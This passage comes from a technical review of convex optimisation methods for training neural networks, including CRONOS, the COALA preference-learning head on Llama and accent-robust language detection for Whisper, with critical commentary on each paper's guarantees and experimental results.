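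Convex training did not make the ReLU networks more accurate overall. Across 20 of the data sets, their median test accuracy was higher than with Adam on 7, equal on 4 and lower on 9. But convex training was more reliable. The convex ReLU networks never trailed Adam by more than 7 percentage points, while Adam reached only 36.5% on a data set of fetal heart recordings where convex training reached 89.9%. With gated units, SGD reached 4.5% on a protein data set, compared with 82.1% for convex training.

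Mishkin and colleagues also trained gated networks on two image data sets, with these test accuracies:

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| R-FISTA (convex) | 97.6% | 56.4% |
| SGD | 97.2% | 54.3% |
| Adagrad | 97.5% | 54.2% |
| Adam | 98.0% | 50.1% |

These results, from 2022, were far from the state of the art even then. The deep ReLU networks in Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison reached 96% on CIFAR-10, and large pre-trained image models have exceeded 99% since about 2020. Most of this gap must come from the two-layer gated model itself, because no training method got it above 57%.

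### CRONOS

*CRONOS* (Feng, Frangella and Pilanci, 2024) returns to ADMM but solves its linear system only approximately, with the conjugate gradient method. This method needs only products of the system's matrix with vectors, which a GPU can compute from X and the patterns without storing F or G. It takes more iterations the further apart the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues are, so CRONOS uses a preconditioner, a transformation that brings the eigenvalues closer together. CRONOS multiplies the matrix by 10 to 20 random vectors to approximate the largest eigenvalues and their directions, then rescales those directions.

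Feng and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the average of the iterates is within order 1/K of the sampled optimum and violates the constraints by at most order 1/K. They give a total time of order ndP²/ε, up to logarithmic factors, which is linear in n and d, whereas solving the system exactly takes time proportional to d³.

The proof assumes that the eigenvalues of FᵀF/ρ + GᵀG decay fast enough for a small preconditioner to work. This is doubtful when there are many patterns. GᵀG has 2P diagonal blocks, each equal to XᵀX because (2Dᵢ − I)² is the identity, so every large eigenvalue of XᵀX appears 2P times in GᵀG. With more than 20 patterns, a rank-20 preconditioner cannot capture all the copies, and the preconditioned system remains at least as badly conditioned as I + XᵀX. ADMM still converges if the conjugate gradient method runs long enough, but the paper's running-time bound does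 not hold in general.

The experiments also stopped after five rounds of ADMM, when a guarantee of order 1/K is still weak. Their results therefore show how well a partly converged solver performs and aren't evidence about global optima.

Feng and colleagues tested CRONOS on two-layer networks in these settings:

| Task | Classes | Features | CRONOS | Best baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | pixels | 85.8% | 78.6% (Adam) |
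| IMDb film reviews | 2 | GPT-2 | 77.7% | 73.7% (AdamW) |
| IMDb film reviews | 2 | GPT-2 after fine-tuning | 93.9% | 93.7% (AdamW) |

On Fashion-MNIST, all methods trained a network with 64 hidden units, but the baselines used batches of 10,000 images, which allowed only six updates per pass through the 60,000 training images. Two-layer networks usually score above 85% on this data set with ordinary batch sizes, so the baselines probably had too few updates.

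For the film reviews, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, converted each text into features, and CRONOS learned to separate positive from negative reviews. The baseline had only a linear layer on top of GPT-2, so some of CRONOS's 4-point advantage may come from its additional layer. When Feng and colleagues averaged over several batches of data, CRONOS scored 74.7%, one point above AdamW's best run. A single pass of ordinary, non-convex fine-tuning on labelled reviews raised accuracy with CRONOS by about 16 points.

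The baselines were very sensitive to the learning rate. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, Adam's accuracy ranged from 12% to 79% over five randomly chosen rates. CRONOS needs less tuning than Adam because it has no learning rate and converges for any ρ. But Feng and colleagues still varied ρ from 0.001 to 1 across tasks, along with the number of conjugate gradient iterations.

### Deep networks: only the last block is convex

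CRONOS-AM extends CRONOS to deeper networks. It treats the last two layers as a two-layer network whose data matrix is the output of the earlier layers. Training alternates between five rounds of CRONOS on the last two layers and one pass of D-adapted Adam, a version of Adam that sets its own learning rate, on the earlier ones.

The convex guarantee applies only while the earlier layers stay fixed. Changing them changes the features and activation patterns, so the previous solution may violate the new cone constraints. Feng and colleagues do not prove that the whole procedure converges, and they leave open whether it has a provable advantage over ordinary stochastic methods.

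They tested it on a four-layer network with images from two classes of CIFAR-10 and two classes of ImageNet, a large image collection usually used with 1,000 classes. The table shows the best validation accuracy of each method:

| Method | CIFAR-10, two classes | ImageNet, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| CRONOS-AM | 90.50% | 88.47% |
| D-adapted Adam alone | 90.15% | 87.96% |
| Adam | 89.80% | 88.47% |
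| AdamW | 90.25% | 87.46% |
| Yogi | 90.84% | 88.47% |
| Shampoo | 89.15% | 89.72% |
| SGD | 87.75% | 87.46% |

The most informative baseline is D-adapted Adam, because CRONOS-AM uses it for the earlier layers. Replacing it with convex optimisation in the last two layers improved accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The ImageNet scores in the table are all consistent with a validation set of 399 images (88.47% is 353 out of 399). If the set was that size, CRONOS-AM classified two more images correctly than D-adapted Adam and five fewer than Shampoo, differences that could easily be due to chance. All methods finished the ImageNet task in about five seconds or less, which also suggests that they used a small part of ImageNet.

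Feng and colleagues also tried a small convolutional network. CRONOS-AM was somewhat worse than the other methods on CIFAR-10 but quickly reached high accuracy on reduced ImageNet images. These experiments show that a convex step can work inside the training of a deep network, but not that it leads to a better network.

### COALA: a convex head on a language model

In preference learning, the training data consist of prompts with a preferred and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred responses. Feng and Pilanci leave the language model unchanged and train a small network, called a head, on top of it. Their method, COALA, has two stages:

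1. The language model converts each text into a feature vector, which has 4,096 entries for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. CRONOS then trains a two-layer ReLU network to tell preferred from rejected responses.
2. COALA freezes the first layer of this network and retrains its output weights θ to minimise log(1 + exp(γ − c·yθ·h)). Here h is the output of the hidden layer, y is 1 or −1, and c and γ are constants. This is a form of logistic regression, which is convex in θ.

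To generate text, the language model proposes likely next tokens (words or parts of words). At every fifth token, the head scores these candidates, and the program raises the probability of those with high scores.

The guarantees cover training the head on fixed features. In the first stage, the error after K rounds is of order 1/K. In the second, the error is of order 1/k² after k iterations of accelerated gradient descent, but the published algorithm uses AdamW instead. Neither result shows that the features contain the information needed to judge a response, or that the head improves the generated text.

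The features are more informative on some data sets than on others. With Llama-3.1-8B, the first-stage classifier's accuracy was 90.4% on film reviews and 71.0% on EduFeedback, a set of artificial tutoring conversations. On UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, it was only 57.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

Feng and Pilanci report 1,805 TFLOPs (trillions of operations) for COALA on EduFeedback with Llama-3.1-8B, which is 17.6% of the 10,253 they report for DPO. The ratio is 17.0% for Mistral-7B and 35% for the much smaller GPT-2. COALA plausibly needs less compute, because it never updates the language model. But the reported figures cannot be the total compute used in training. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations to process one token, so 10,253 TFLOPs would cover only about 11 tokens per training pair. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain. COALA does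 need less memory, since it ran on a 24 GB GPU while DPO ran on a 40 GB one.

On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4 and corrects for length. The win rates for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training data | COALA | DPO | ORPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduFeedback | 40.9% | 40.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| IMDb | 27.6% | 21.8% | 12.1% | 8.2% |
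| UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 18.9% | 12.9% | 7.4% |

ORPO is another preference method. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations was the starting point for the other methods. COALA did at least as well as DPO on all three data sets, though the difference on EduFeedback was negligible.

The DPO baseline may have been poorly tuned, since it made the starting model worse. On MT-Bench, which grades answers from 1 to 10, DPO with UltraFeedback lowered Llama's score from 5.0 to 3.9, while COALA raised it from 5.0 to 6.1 and ORPO raised it to 6.0.

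Feng and Pilanci also asked 107 people, 50 from a deep learning class and 57 from the technology industry, to choose the best of four responses to each question. On educational questions, participants chose COALA 39.1% of the time and DPO 28.8%, each with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the 95% intervals overlap. On film reviews, the shares were 42.7% and 24.8%, and the intervals fall just short of overlapping.

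These intervals reflect only the number of people, but the results also varied greatly between questions. For example, 65.4% chose COALA's explanation of a sonata, but only 30.8% chose its answer on the most valuable work of art, where DPO did better. With only 25 questions per category, results for other questions are more uncertain than the intervals suggest.

### Recognising languages despite accents

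Speech recognition programs such as Whisper first identify the language and then transcribe the words. If Whisper mistakes Singaporean English for Malay, the transcript is useless. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) replaces Whisper's language detector with a convex head and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. CRONOS trains the head, whose input is the average of the features that Whisper's encoder computes from a recording.

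With 16,000 recordings in five languages and 24 accents, the detection accuracies were:

| Detector | Whisper-Small | Whisper-Large-v3 | MMS-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 71.5% | 80.3% | 67.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 93.9% | 95.0% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary two-layer network | 77.4% | 96.1% | 86.1% |
| Convex head | 97.2% | 98.1% | 97.0% |

MMS-1B is another multilingual speech model. For Whisper-Small, the new head reduced the word error rate from 139% to 32%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain extra words.) Much of the improvement comes from decoding in the right language.

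The comparison with the ordinary network does not show that convex training was necessary. A two-layer network with 256 hidden units can represent any five-class linear classifier of these features, yet with Whisper-Small it reached only 77.4%, 16 points below the linear support vector machine. This suggests a training problem. The convex head's lead of about 3 points over the linear support vector machine with Whisper is more meaningful, because support vector machines also learn by convex optimisation. With MMS-1B, the convex head's advantage over every alternative was much larger.

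Training the convex head took 64 seconds, compared with 840 for the ordinary network. Feng and colleagues also report that it used 13 times fewer operations, but all their operation counts equal the training time multiplied by 218.4 trillion operations per second, so they are not a separate measurement.

The trained weights also provide a robustness certificate. Let B be the head's total norm, the sum of the lengths of all the blocks vᵢ and wᵢ. By the bound from the section on fixed gates, moving the features by a distance δ changes each language's score by at most Bδ. If g is the gap between the two highest scores, the predicted language stays the same whenever δ is less than g/(2B). With g = 1 and B = 10, the features could move by any distance less than 0.05 without changing the prediction.

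Any two-layer ReLU network has such a certificate, but convex training with this penalty keeps B small. The certificate covers changes in the features. Extending it to changes in the recording requires a bound on how much the encoder's output can change when its input changes. Feng and colleagues note that such bounds can be extremely pessimistic for deep encoders.

### Robust training

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to cause a large error. One defence is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. Computing this constant is NP-hard, but semidefinite programming can give an upper bound. Yin and Lesage-Landry add such a bound to the training objective as a penalty, in place of weight decay.

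One method starts from a trained network and keeps its activation patterns and output weights fixed. Finding the best hidden weights is then a convex problem if the auxiliary numbers used to compute the Lipschitz bound are also fixed. The algorithm alternates between updating these numbers and solving for the hidden weights. Each step is solved to optimality and the current network remains feasible, so the objective never rises above its starting value. The result may still not be a global optimum, because the fixed patterns and output weights may be poor choices.

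Mishkin and colleagues put the patterns of a trained network into the usual convex programme. Each pattern got two blocks, so the new network could have twice as many hidden units, and any improvement may come from the additional units. Yin and Lesage-Landry keep each unit's sign, which makes the comparison fair.

Experiments with 100 hidden units on UCI regression data measured the error without an attack and under attacks of two sizes. The starting networks came from SGD, adversarial training, or a non-convex ADMM method for the Lipschitz penalty. On a computer hardware data set, the method achieved the lowest median error at all attack sizes from each of the three starting points. On three other data sets, it did so from only one or two starting points. So the guaranteed improvement in the objective often, but not always, improves robustness.

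Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, minimise the loss under the worst possible perturbation of each training point. For ReLU networks, they use a programme by Bai and colleagues that tightens the cone constraints so that no hidden unit can switch within a distance r of any training point. In this region, the network is a linear function with some weight vector θ. For a point x with label y = ±1, the lowest value of y times the output is therefore

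yθ·x − r‖θ‖.

This is a concave function of the weights, so the worst-case hinge loss is convex. But the programme excludes every network with a unit that switches near a training point, including some that classify all the perturbed points correctly.

For networks with degree-two activations, the programme is exact because the output is a quadratic function of the input, and minimising a quadratic over a ball has an exact convex dual even if the quadratic is not convex. The result is a semidefinite programme with one additional multiplier per training point. On a breast cancer data set, adversarial training kept accuracy at 76% under the strongest attack, compared with 15% for standard convex training.

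Kuelbs and colleagues also retrained the last two layers of an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, with both types of activation. Both versions resisted attacks significantly better than the same architecture trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. But that method is designed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, so it is not a demanding baseline for robustness. For the large ReLU problem, they replaced the cone constraints with penalties and used standard gradient methods. This makes training faster, but the weights may not satisfy the constraints exactly.

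### The limits of scale

All these solvers work with the whole data matrix, so memory limits how much data they can handle. The table shows the memory needed in single precision for one output and 100 patterns. ADMM stores several copies of the variables and constraint values.

| Data | n | d | Data matrix | Variables, one copy | Constraint values, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pixels | 50,000 | 3,072 | 0.6 GB | 2.5 MB | 40 MB |
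| Llama features, EduFeedback | 118,090 | 4,096 | 1.9 GB | 3.3 MB | 94 MB |
| One million ImageNet images at 512 × 512 | 1,000,000 | 786,432 | 3,100 GB | 630 MB | 800 MB |

With nothing else in memory, the 24 GB GPU used for CRONOS could hold about 7,600 images of the largest size. The last two columns grow in proportion to P, so with 10,000 patterns, one copy of the ImageNet constraint values would take 80 GB.

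Time is also a problem, because every iteration of R-FISTA and every conjugate gradient iteration in CRONOS processes all the training examples. Five rounds of CRONOS with 50 conjugate gradient iterations each therefore require at least 250 passes over the data. SGD updates the weights after every small batch, so it can make thousands of updates in a single pass.

Features from a pre-trained model make both problems manageable, which helps explain why COALA and the language detector use them. But the convex head can use only the information that non-convex training put into those features. Feng and Pilanci expect COALA to fall behind full fine-tuning when the features miss relevant distinctions, as in nuanced creative writing, or when the task requires the model to generate text in a fundamentally different way.

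None of these papers trains a large model end to end by convex optimisation. Mishkin and colleagues suggest training deeper networks one layer at a time, which would make each step convex but would not guarantee the best combination of layers. For language detection, Feng and colleagues propose differentiating through the convex programme's solution to train the speech encoder along with the head. The features could then adapt to the task, but the joint problem would again be non-convex.
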